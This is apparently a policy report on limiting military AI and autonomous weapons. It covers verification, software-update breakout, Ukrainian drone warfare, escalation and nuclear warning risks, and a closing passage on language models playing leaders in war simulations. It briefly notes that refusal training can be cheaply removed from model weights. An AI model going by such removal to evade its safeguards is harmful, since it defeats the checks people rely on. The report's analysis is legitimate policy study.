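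Monitoring large computing facilities would probably miss the software in a drone. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed to reach a given score on a standard test of image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, which reduced it to about one four-thousandth of the original amount. Recognising objects in pictures is much of what a drone must do to find a truck or a soldier. A trained model needs far less computing to run than to train, and it can spread quickly. Programmers released open versions of GPT-3, a well-known language model, 14 months after the original. An army could adapt an open model without a large facility of its own.

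### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has focused on large AI models. Fujimoto and Benz want governments to agree which parts of a military AI system inspectors may see, such as weights, code, training data and logs, and to build equipment that monitors computing used for military AI. They would monitor only military systems, to avoid burdening civilian companies. The value of this monitoring depends on their hypothesis that military AI systems that use more computing are more dangerous, which they propose to test. Monitoring only military facilities would also miss a model that a civilian company trained and an army then adapted.

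In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They say rivals would need to know that the AI systems they can see are unable or unwilling to help with such an attack, and that no hidden systems exist. Ruling out hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing across the country to check for secret data centres.

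Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has its weights can cheaply undo that training. Patell and Guest conclude that the United States might have to show that nobody had changed a model since rivals checked it. The same would be true of a drone trained to wait for approval. Patell and Guest also discuss a 2025 proposal to build limits into AI chips, but its designers thought the technology might take several years to develop.

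Coe and Vaynman suggested letting a neutral third party inspect weapons and report only whether a state complied. This would help if both sides trusted the inspectors to keep secrets, though the CIA's conduct in Iraq makes such trust harder. Politics may matter as much as technology. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, for example after a change of leader, can lead states to accept agreements they would otherwise have refused. States that had relied on informal understandings choose light monitoring, while those that had expected deception insist on intensive verification.

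### A breakout by software update

The methods above differ in how quickly they would reveal a breach. The repeated prisoner's dilemma can help judge whether a method is fast enough. With the payoffs used earlier, restraint held when the lag between a breach and the victim's response was no more than six periods.

Suppose two neighbouring armies each have 10,000 drones and have agreed that a person must approve every attack on people. One army secretly writes and tests software that removes the approval step. Using it in peacetime would gain the army almost nothing, so it stores the software until war comes, then sends the update to all its drones in one night.

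If each period is a week of war, the agreement survives a lag of up to six weeks between a violation and the victim's response. The victim might need two weeks to notice that enemy drones still find soldiers despite heavy jamming, and two more to confirm the violation from wreckage. Whether it could respond in the remaining two weeks would depend on its preparations and its politics.

| Victim | Weeks to confirm | Weeks to decide | Weeks to respond | Total lag | Does restraint hold? |
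|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has its own software ready | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Barely |
| Has software ready, but its government hesitates | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 | No |
| Has to develop the software | 4 | 1 | 20 | 25 | No |

A government may hesitate to respond to a rival's breach. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the Virginia think tank that criticised Putin's New START offer, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on breaches because it wants to protect the arms control process. The slow American response to the 9M729 missile fits that argument, but Washington reacted to the Krasnoyarsk radar within months.

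An army best deters a rival from cheating by keeping its own military AI software in reserve, much as stocks of gas deterred gas attacks in the Second World War. A ban on developing such software would therefore weaken deterrence unless inspectors could enforce it on both sides. But if both armies keep the software ready, either can break the agreement overnight.

Limits on the number, range or payload of weapons would survive a software update better than a rule about approval. An update cannot turn 100 uncrewed bombers into 1,000, so these limits would still restrain an army that broke every rule about software. They suit large machines, which take years to build and are hard to hide, better than small drones that armies can assemble from civilian parts.

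Other limits would survive because rivals could quickly detect a breach. If two countries agreed to keep armed drones 50 kilometres from their border in peacetime, radar could show a breach within minutes, whether a person or software was flying the drones. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* similarly predicts that future negotiators will concentrate on weapons that states can monitor well enough and on behaviour that could accidentally escalate a crisis.

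A limit can also survive a slow response if cheating brings little advantage. If T, the payoff from cheating, were 3.5 instead of 5, the agreement would survive a lag of 15 weeks, which is enough time for the hesitant government in the table to respond but not for the army with no software. Cheating on the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people might bring a similarly small advantage where radio links work well and remotely piloted drones can be used instead. Heavy jamming would raise T again, so an army would have the strongest reason to send the update when its rival would find it hardest to prove that it had.

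## Does a state that keeps the rules lose to one that breaks them?

The United States kept to the ban on biological weapons for years while the Soviet Union broke it, and lost little because it did not want the weapons. Armies do want autonomous drones, so sceptics of a treaty limiting them expect a worse result, with one army waiting for human approval of each attack while the other does not.

### The case against a ban

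The best-known official version of this argument comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise on keeping America's lead in AI. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, opposes a global ban on AI-enabled and autonomous weapons. The commissioners thought that states could neither define these weapons nor verify a ban. They also expected Russian and Chinese promises to be "empty", so a ban would mainly put pressure on countries that obey international law.

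Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. The limit takes away something valuable in battle.
2. The rival accepts the limit and cheats.
3. The state that complies does not discover the cheating, or does not answer it, in time.
4. It cannot make up for the missing weapon in other ways.
5. The gap is large enough for the rival to attack, or to win concessions by threatening to.

The conclusion depends on all five steps. A sceptic who gave each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the whole argument about a 17% chance. A government that fears losing a war might still find that risk too high.

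At the February 2026 summit on military AI, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves compared with adversaries. He still favoured some rules. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), he said that the speed at which Russia and China were moving made it more urgent both to develop AI and to use it responsibly. Several people at the summit said tension between the United States and Europe was another reason some governments would not sign its voluntary principles.

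### What autonomy adds when the radio link fails

Most Ukrainian attack drones are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut the radio link within 200 to 300 metres. Final guidance lets the pilot lock the drone onto a target from outside this zone, so the drone can cross it without the radio link.

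The most cited figures come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The interviewees said autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% would cut the average number of drones needed per hit from six or seven to one or two. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law made a guidance module that cost about $50 to $100. If a drone cost $500 without the module and $600 with it, the average cost of a hit at those success rates would fall from about $3,300 to $800.

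These numbers are uncertain because no one has published a controlled comparison and some of the people interviewed sell the modules. Highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50% without help, so a good crew would gain much less than a new one. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* collected more sceptical accounts in mid-2025. One drone commander said trees confused the software and it could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. A pilot said it handled moving targets badly. Ukrainian units had first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, but lost interest by June after a company sold them cheap kits without training.

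By 2026 the technology had improved. The journalist David Axe argued in July that AI guidance had largely solved the jamming problem, first for short-range FPV drones and then for fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front (*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, 2026). Ukraine's defence ministry and its technology agency, Brave1, said that AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold during the year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. In their trials, each drone had to find a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, the kind of task pilots had complained about a year earlier. But the strike count does not show how many strikes hit their targets, and the ministry has an interest in reporting good news.

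Production figures are less complete. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it contracted for. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS paper, estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. This was a goal, so it doesn't show how many arrived. Many of the suppliers are small Ukrainian firms that sell a camera, a chip and software to fit other companies' drones. One of the new long-range drones, the Hornet, comes from Swift Beat, an American company led by Schmidt, the commission's former chair.

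### What the operator still does

Most of this gain does not depend on machines choosing targets. In the systems that CSIS described, the pilot confirms a target before the software takes over, so most proposed limits would not affect the best-documented benefit. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) likewise found in March that people still made most of the decisions when drones used AI.

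Letting a machine select targets matters more where nobody can see the target in time. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, said that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards an approximate area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). If that is accurate, and no operator approves each target, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon system.

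Other accounts suggest more human involvement. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* in September 2026 said that operators would remain necessary for some time. They can guide a drone to the right area, where it searches alone, but a drone that flies 200 kilometres on its own could make an error and attack friendly troops or civilians. Activists told the Associated Press in November that armies had used drones that strike independently only in select instances, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Some of the disagreement may be over what "in the loop" means, since it might include a person who chose the area.

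Politicians can also overstate what the software does. In his speech to the February summit, *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM* (2026), Brekelmans said that the 117 drones Ukraine used against Russian bombers in June 2025 had navigated autonomously and identified their targets. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads a Ukrainian organisation that trains drone crews, told Euromaidan Press that the AI had mainly stabilised the drones and helped their operators, and had not made decisions about targets.

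Autonomy also lets an army fight with fewer people. A pilot struggles to control more than five drones at once, while software might one day control hundreds. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and its commanders want machines to replace its own troops in direct combat. A limit on autonomy could therefore hurt an outnumbered army more than a large one. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, predicted that by 2027 people would be partly or wholly removed from decisions about attacking targets. If he is right, a ban would take away more than the 2026 evidence indicates.

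### How much each limit gives up

The commission argued against banning the whole class of weapons. An army would give up less under a narrower rule, as a comparison of common tasks shows. The middle column follows the ICRC's proposal, which would ban autonomous attacks on people and limit other autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature.

| Task | Total ban | ICRC proposal | A person approves every target |
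|---|---|---|---|
| Steer to a truck that a person has chosen | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fire automatically at incoming missiles | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Search a road for tanks | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Search for civilian vans that soldiers are using | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Search a trench for soldiers | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Keep forbidden software in reserve | Forbidden | Doubtful | Allowed, if the rule covers only use |

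A total ban would take away defences that armed forces have relied on for decades. Warships, for example, carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person, who might be too slow. A rule that required approval of every target would take away these defences too, unless it exempted them. The commission also warned that requiring approval of each step in an attack might lead commanders to choose unguided weapons, which could kill more civilians.

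The ICRC's proposal would leave much of the long-range campaign against Russian supplies intact, since drones could still search for tanks and military trucks on their own. But a person would have to choose targets like the van that a Hornet is about to hit in Axe's article, because a van that an army has borrowed is not military by nature. Near the front, the proposal would also stop drones from searching for infantry on their own.

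A state that accepted the experts' phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" might give up almost nothing, because a commander could claim to satisfy it by choosing the type of target, the area and the time. The commission's own position was close to this. It held that a person who authorises an attack on a group of targets stays accountable even if the weapon completes the later steps alone. The commissioners added that a weapon left in a city might need a person's approval more often than one under water.

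### Rivals who cheat and rivals who refuse

The commission offered little direct evidence that Russia and China would break a ban. It pointed out that neither had published anything like the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, and that Russia had sent poorly performing unmanned vehicles into combat in Syria. Russia's conduct under earlier treaties is a stronger reason for suspicion than either country's secrecy.

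In November 2026, however, Russia was resisting a treaty rather than preparing to cheat on one. A treaty's wording determines whether its members must follow it against a rival that refuses to join. Under Article 7 of the CCW, a protocol binds its parties toward each other, and toward an outsider only if the outsider accepts and applies the rules. A state that joined a new protocol would therefore not be bound by it toward Russia if Russia stayed out, unless the protocol said otherwise. Members of the 1997 landmine treaty, by contrast, promise never to use the mines "under any circumstances". A treaty on that model would bind Ukraine, if it joined, whatever Russia did.

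RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, listed Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol in November or were ready to. One reason may be that Ukraine would give up nothing in the current war if the protocol followed Article 7 and Russia refused it.

A rival that joins the treaty and cheats would find it harder to keep targeting software effective in secret than missiles, because the software needs constant correction. CSIS reported that Ukrainian developers have to keep retraining their models on new battlefield data as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage, and the head of the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics said that no system succeeds without frontline experience. An army that hid its forbidden software until war began would be using a first version. Even after years of war, Russia's target recognition still made a significant number of errors, the analyst Rob Lee said in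 December (UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, 2026). But a cheating state could gather much of the data legally, from drones whose operators choose the targets, or test the software in a war against someone outside the treaty.

The commission itself accepted that an unverifiable promise can be useful. It recommended that the United States, Russia and China each declare that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It argued that a country has less reason to build a risky automatic system if it is confident its rivals have none. Arms-control experts had pressed the commission on the danger of nuclear escalation (Klare, 2021, *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*). The two cases differ in the reward for cheating, which is small for automatic nuclear launch and could be large for drones under heavy jamming.

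### The cost of a year's delay

The war in Ukraine gives some idea of the harm a technological gap can do. In 2024 Russia began fielding drones that pilots steer through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam. The Atlantic Council judged that over seven months these drones helped make Ukraine's position in the Russian region of Kursk increasingly unsustainable, and Ukrainian troops withdrew in March 2025. No law had kept Ukraine from building such drones earlier, and its army received 374,000 of them in 2025. Ukraine lost its foothold in Russia partly because of the gap, but it did not lose the war, and it needed about a year to field its own fibre-optic drones in large numbers.

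An army that discovered cheating on a ban might respond faster or slower than that. CSIS found that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the software much harder to copy. The army would therefore need its own software.

### What an obedient state may still do

Guns and interceptor drones can destroy an attacking drone whether a person or a program chose its target. Jamming is a weaker defence against an autonomous drone, so a state that expected cheating would put more money into guns and interceptors. None of the three limits would forbid interceptors whose operators choose which incoming aircraft to attack.

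Such defences have given Ukraine only partial protection. It expanded its interceptor force in the spring of 2026, and in May its interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types. Russia then launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine began shooting down fewer drones. Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*, which relays an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Texty, attributes this to leaders who had not expected the faster drones. Ukraine's General Staff later claimed to have shot down nearly 60% of one jet-powered type over three months, and up to 80% in some attacks (UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*).

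A complying state may also use permitted substitutes. Fibre-optic drones keep a person in control however heavy the jamming. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian technology executive, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that they had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting. By April 2026 Ukraine's army had received about 344,000 of them, more than 92% of the previous year's total, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). But sharp rises in component prices threatened supplies, and the cable limits the drones' range. The Atlantic Council puts the range at over 30 kilometres, far too short to reach convoys 150 miles (about 240 kilometres) away.

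In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, substitutes and defences raise S, the payoff to a state that complies while its rival cheats. If S is 0.7 instead of 0 during a six-period lag, the complying state's total is about 8.6 instead of 5.3, compared with 10 if both sides had armed from the start. This removes most of the loss, even though the rival cheats just as much.

Research is another hedge, provided the limit allows it, as the INF Treaty did. A state could keep forbidden targeting software in a laboratory and use it to test its own defences. Its rival might reasonably suspect that the state was preparing to break the limit.

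Finally, a state can leave the CCW or a single protocol with a year's notice under Article 9, but if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the fighting is over. The landmine treaty has a similar rule with six months' notice. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in 2025, while they were at peace, and were out by February 2026. Ukraine was already at war, so it could not leave until the war ended. It announced instead that it was suspending the treaty, which has no clause allowing this.

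A withdrawal clause of this kind helps a state that sees danger early enough to leave, but not one that discovers the cheating on the first day of a war. Nuclear treaties have usually had shorter notice periods, such as three months for New START, and no rule that keeps members bound during a war. Under general treaty law, a state specially affected by another party's serious breach can also suspend the treaty between the two of them. This right does not cover provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, and lawyers could argue that a ban on autonomous attacks on people is such a provision.

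The commission worried that a ban would make it harder for American forces to fight alongside allies that had joined it. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions addresses this problem by letting its members take part in military operations with countries that have not joined, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could include a similar clause.

### The opposite worry

The commission compared an America that has autonomous weapons with one that has given them up, but without limits, many other countries and armed groups may get the weapons too. The BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats* reported that critics thought the commission's advice could drive an "irresponsible" arms race, and a commentary in East Asia Forum (2021) urged Biden to reject the advice.

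Low cost is the main reason to expect the weapons to spread. The guidance modules sell for less than many phones, developers build on open-source programs, and CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day. In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. An engineer at Twist Robotics called AI-guided FPV drones "a poor man's Javelin", after the expensive American anti-tank missile. Countries that have spent heavily on tanks and ships have the most to lose if almost anyone can find and destroy that equipment cheaply.

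Human rights groups also fear that terrorists or repressive police forces could program a swarm to kill everyone who wears a red sweater or carries a poster, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*.

A treaty between states would only partly prevent this. The commission expected makeshift weapons built from commercial parts to be very hard to control through regulation, and recommended sharing intelligence and police work instead. Evidence from Russian drones supports that expectation. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* examined 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian unmanned systems and found that more than half, mostly ordinary commercial electronics, came from US-based companies. Russia can get these parts while at war and under Western sanctions, so a treaty will not keep them from everyone else.

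States still control combat-tested software and large collections of battlefield video, which armed groups would find hard to copy. The commission suggested building in features that stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming a weapon. A treaty could require such features and, like the protocol on blinding lasers, ban transfers. That could delay the spread of the best systems, even if simple ones became common.

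### Where the argument holds

Suppose a country of ten million people borders a much larger one and has no nuclear weapons or dependable allies. Both join a treaty that bans autonomous weapons, including research on them, and binds its members in all circumstances. The larger country secretly keeps its software and tests it abroad. When it invades, it jams the smaller country's radio-controlled drones. Fibre-optic drones hold the front for a while but can't reach the invader's supply lines. The smaller country gives notice that it is leaving the treaty, but because it is already at war, it remains bound. In this case the treaty has helped the invader.

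Several changes to the treaty would each remove a different step in the argument. Under the ICRC's proposal, the smaller country could send autonomous drones after military trucks and fuel tankers far behind the front. If the treaty allowed research, the country could have software ready when it found evidence of cheating, though it would still need a legal way out of the treaty. Under Article 7 of the CCW, it would not be bound towards a neighbour that had refused to join. None of these changes would help much if its government saw the danger but failed to prepare.

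The United States is in a much stronger position than this imaginary country. Its nuclear weapons deter an attack at home, and its aircraft and long-range missiles can do much of what autonomous drones do. The ICRC's ban would probably weaken it only a little in most wars. A total ban would weaken it more, especially in a war near China's coast, where its forces would be far from their bases and facing large numbers of Chinese missiles. Its ships' survival there could depend on automatic defences. The commission's case against a total ban is therefore strong, but that doesn't mean the United States would lose by accepting a narrower one.

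## Would limits on military AI make a crisis less likely to turn into war?

Even a limit that places little burden on an army needs some benefit to justify it. Supporters expect limits to make crises calmer by preventing a machine's mistake from starting the fighting and giving leaders time to think. But AI could make a crisis more likely to turn into war in several ways, and a rule that blocks one of them may do nothing about the others.

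### Machines that react to each other

Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer warn that opposing autonomous systems could react to each other faster than people can intervene. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists the result, a "flash war", among the dangers that writers on AI expect. According to the Center for a New American Security's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Chinese scholars speak of a battlefield "singularity" and Americans of "hyperwar" to describe fighting so fast that armies hand control to machines, even if their leaders would rather not. A stray shot that officers might otherwise contain could then become a catastrophe before anyone stepped in.

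Suppose two uncrewed patrol fleets meet in disputed waters, and each answers every incoming shot with two of its own, three seconds later. If the ammunition lasts, one stray shot would lead to a tenth reply of 1,024 shots half a minute later. If a person had to approve each reply and took five minutes, the tenth would come after 50 minutes, and the two governments might have spoken by then. If each fleet could fire only one shot for each incoming one, the exchange would not grow, even without human approval.

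A rule requiring human approval would slow an exchange of automated fire, and a cap on automatic replies would keep it small. Rules that keep armed fleets apart might prevent the first shot. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would do little here, because it would still let machines attack warships. Human approval would not help much either if officers accepted each reply recommended by software within seconds. CNAS expects the race for speed to involve such software as well as weapons.

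Autonomous systems could also mishandle a slow confrontation. A commander can tell a human crew to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" and expect sensible behaviour in situations nobody foresaw. An autonomous system follows its programming even where the commander would have wanted something else, so a government that sends one into a crisis gives up some control over how its forces respond. CNAS made this point before the arrival of today's language models, which can interpret such an order, though not always consistently.

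### Fewer lives at risk

A government may take more risks when it has no crews to lose. CNAS adds that leaders might become bolder if they believed AI made attacks more precise or victory more likely, or more cautious if they saw AI as uniquely dangerous. Drones have already been involved in incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz.

Losing a machine can make restraint easier, however. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, which he thought out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Uncrewed patrols could make clashes more frequent but each clash less dangerous. The real figures are unknown, but if crewed patrols had two clashes a year, each with a 2% chance of leading to war, and uncrewed patrols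 had ten, the uncrewed patrols would be safer only if each clash carried a risk below about 0.4%.

Limits on autonomy would barely affect this problem, since a remotely piloted drone protects its operator as well as an autonomous one does. To address it, rules would have to cover all uncrewed systems, whatever their software, for example by limiting how many a navy may have or how close to a rival's coast they may patrol, but the Geneva talks concern only autonomous weapons.

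### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

Nuclear states put missiles on trucks and submarines so that some would survive a surprise attack. Horowitz describes how AI might expose them. Drones could follow the trucks while software combined data from many sensors to locate the missiles almost in real time. Sensors in narrow seas, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines. Task Force Ocean, a project of the US Office of Naval Research, set out to collect data on the oceans and train software to track better than people do. A government that expected to lose its hidden missiles might fire them first.

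Horowitz doubts that such an attack would be easy. A truck carrying a launcher keeps moving while the attacker relays its position and sends a missile. Small underwater drones lack the power to follow a submarine for long, and communicating under water is difficult. Even an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of 40 launchers would have only about a 13% chance of destroying them all (0.95^40), and on average two would survive. That risk would deter many attackers, but it might not reassure the threatened country's leaders, who would not know how well the tracking worked and might think two missiles too few.

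A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover the sensors and analysis software that create this danger, because they do not attack anything. A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons would not remove the danger either, since a frightened leader could still order an early launch. Limits on the accurate missiles that would destroy the launchers would help more, as would zones where neither side hunts the other's submarines. But submarine hunters also hide, so neither side could easily check that the other was staying out.

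### False alarms and misplaced trust

AI could look for signs of a missile launch, but there is no large set of data from real nuclear attacks to train it on. Horowitz notes that engineers would have to use simulated attacks instead, and an enemy might hack the system or feed it false signals. If officials trusted it completely, they might also cut the number of watch officers, leaving nobody to question a false alarm as a Soviet officer did in 1983.

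False alarms are most dangerous when people already expect an attack. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in ten million, an alarm is about 1,000 times as likely to be false as real, and an officer who assumes a malfunction will nearly always be right. If the chance rises to one in 1,000 during a severe crisis, an alarm is about ten times as likely to be real as false. About one alarm in 11 would still be false, but an officer would have much less reason to doubt any given alarm.

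A requirement for human control would keep that officer at the desk but would not make the officer more sceptical. Requiring a second system to confirm every alarm would help more. If two such systems erred independently, both would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. But systems trained on the same simulated attacks might make the same mistakes. Treaties on autonomous weapons would not normally cover warning software, because it selects no targets. A state could still adopt the confirmation rule on its own, since it would benefit from the rule whatever its rival does.

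Testing could reduce errors in weapons and warning systems. CNAS warns of a "race to the bottom" in which armies skip tests because they think their rivals are skipping them, with the pressure strongest just before and during a war. It suggests that similar competition may have sped up the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. But Horowitz argues that armies want their systems to work and are especially careful with nuclear ones. A legal duty to test would help most where armies are less careful, but it would ease the fear of falling behind only if each side believed the other was testing too.

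The right amount of caution may also change over time. In Horowitz's model, people at first expect too much of a new technology and defer to it. After disappointments, they may trust it too little, as Union generals did in the American Civil War when they preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loaders. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance. A permanent ban on AI in warning systems could prevent accidents in the early years but later deprive officers of a tool that would help them spot false alarms. A rule with a fixed review date would avoid this if the parties could agree on what to change.

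### Retaliation without a decision from the top

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Most of the accounts Horowitz draws on suggest that when Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order.

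Such a system can calm a crisis, because leaders who are sure their side will retaliate do not need to launch on an unconfirmed warning. But if it mistakes something else for an attack while communications are down, it could start a war.

A binding rule that only people may order the use of nuclear weapons would address this danger directly, and most nuclear states have made some pledge of that kind. The rule's effect would depend on its wording. If Perimeter passed the decision to a junior officer in a bunker, a person would still have launched the missiles. The same is true when a government authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, or plans to fire as soon as it detects an attack. Horowitz thinks fear of losing a fast conventional war could encourage both practices. Neither practice would violate a simple promise of human control, so a stronger rule would have to name the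 people who may decide and forbid them to delegate the decision.

In 2018 Vladimir Putin described a nuclear-armed underwater drone, now called Poseidon, that could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. Horowitz fears that such a machine would be more prone to accidents in a crisis because nobody on board could make a judgement. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover it if a person had chosen its target port before it left, because it would not be selecting its own target. A ban on placing nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles that can stay out for months would cover it.

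### How AI could steady a crisis

Faster warning could give leaders more time to decide. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. If officials need 12 minutes to confirm a launch and five to send out orders, the president has 13 minutes to decide. Software that halved the confirmation time would give the president 19. Horowitz expects the extra minutes to allow more careful thinking and reduce the pressure to respond to a false warning. The extra time would disappear if the rival deployed faster missiles, and it would not help if officials trusted wrong results.

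AI could also help a government judge its rival's strength. CNAS suggests that better intelligence might defuse some conflicts by making their outcome easier to foresee, although armies that depend on software are harder to assess from outside. Horowitz adds that uncrewed submarines or bombers that stayed deployed for months could help a small nuclear force survive a first strike, which is an argument against banning them outright. A broad limit on AI decision-support systems would remove the faster warning and better intelligence along with the risks.

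The case for automation is strongest in missile defence, where requiring human approval can seriously weaken the defence. If a ship's radar first detects a missile 20 kilometres away, a missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, would hit in 67 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres a second would hit in 22. In this example, the ship has to hit the missile at least two kilometres out, with an interceptor that flies at 600 metres a second. Tracking takes five seconds, and an operator needs ten more to check the screen and approve the shot.

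| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to impact | 67 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Latest moment to launch the interceptor | 57 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Time to spare after tracking and one approval | 42 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Missiles that one operator can approve in turn | 5 | 1 |

If four of the faster missiles arrived together, the operator could approve a shot at only one of them. If one flew so low that the radar first saw it at ten kilometres, the ship would have less than six seconds to launch, too little time for the operator to approve a shot. A crew can instead make the decision before a missile appears, by switching the defences to automatic when it expects an attack. It can then watch them and switch them off if something goes wrong.

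Most proposals exempt such defences, mainly because of this shortage of time. The weapons are also less of a problem under the law of war than drones that search a city, since they protect a small area and fire at incoming missiles, which have nobody on board. The exemption can also make a crisis safer, because a captain who trusts the ship's defences can wait to find out whether a radar contact is hostile instead of shooting first.

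Defences can still make mistakes, as the Patriot system did in 2003. A treaty could reduce that risk by requiring crews to turn off automatic fire when friendly or civilian aircraft are near, though the crews would have to judge when an attack was more likely than an accident. The case for an exemption is also weaker for nationwide defences that could block a rival's retaliation, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted.

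### Confidence in surviving a first strike

Horowitz thinks the risks a state takes with AI in its nuclear forces depend mainly on whether it expects enough of those forces to survive a first strike. This is why he suggests that North Korea or Pakistan may find automation tempting. A government confident that enough would survive gains little from automatic launch or a hurried warning system, and would still bear the risk of accidents.

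If he is right, a ban on automatic launch systems would appeal most to states that don't need them and least to the states most likely to build them. Agreements that protect retaliatory forces might then reduce the danger more than rules about AI, because such agreements would weaken the motive to automate launches.

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter although it had thousands of warheads, which fits Horowitz's theory only if a country's confidence also depends on whether its leaders and communications would survive an attack. Horowitz also notes that an autocrat who distrusts his soldiers may want software to carry out his orders, even if his missiles are safe from foreign attack. The theory applies less to patrol fleets in disputed waters, where states without nuclear weapons could also clash.

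A brief from RAND, an American research organisation, found that when deterrence fails, a single technology usually helps make the failure possible but is rarely the main cause. The risk was greatest when several technologies together worsened familiar problems. By that reasoning, a limit on one type of AI weapon would seldom decide by itself whether a crisis became a war. It might still matter if the weapon it removed was the one that would have responded automatically when there was little time to decide.

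### A wargame with autonomous weapons

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which RAND researchers published in 2020, drew on a wargame in which players made decisions for the two sides in an imaginary conflict involving AI and autonomous systems. Players changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve, and the speed of the systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

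The players' use of the settings suggests that a legal limit could also affect how they threaten each other. Turning on full autonomy can be a threat because it means no human will be there to hold back. A ban would remove this dangerous way of signalling, but it would also remove a way to show resolve without firing. The threat could also fail, since a rival might not notice that the setting had changed.

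The RAND researchers also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. The game in their exploratory study shows that fast machines can cause escalation that the people involved do not want, but a single game cannot show how often this would happen.

### Crises played by language models

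Researchers have since put language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, in the place of leaders. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight imaginary nations interact over 14 simulated days. In each run, the same model controlled all eight, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack, while another model described the consequences. They ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

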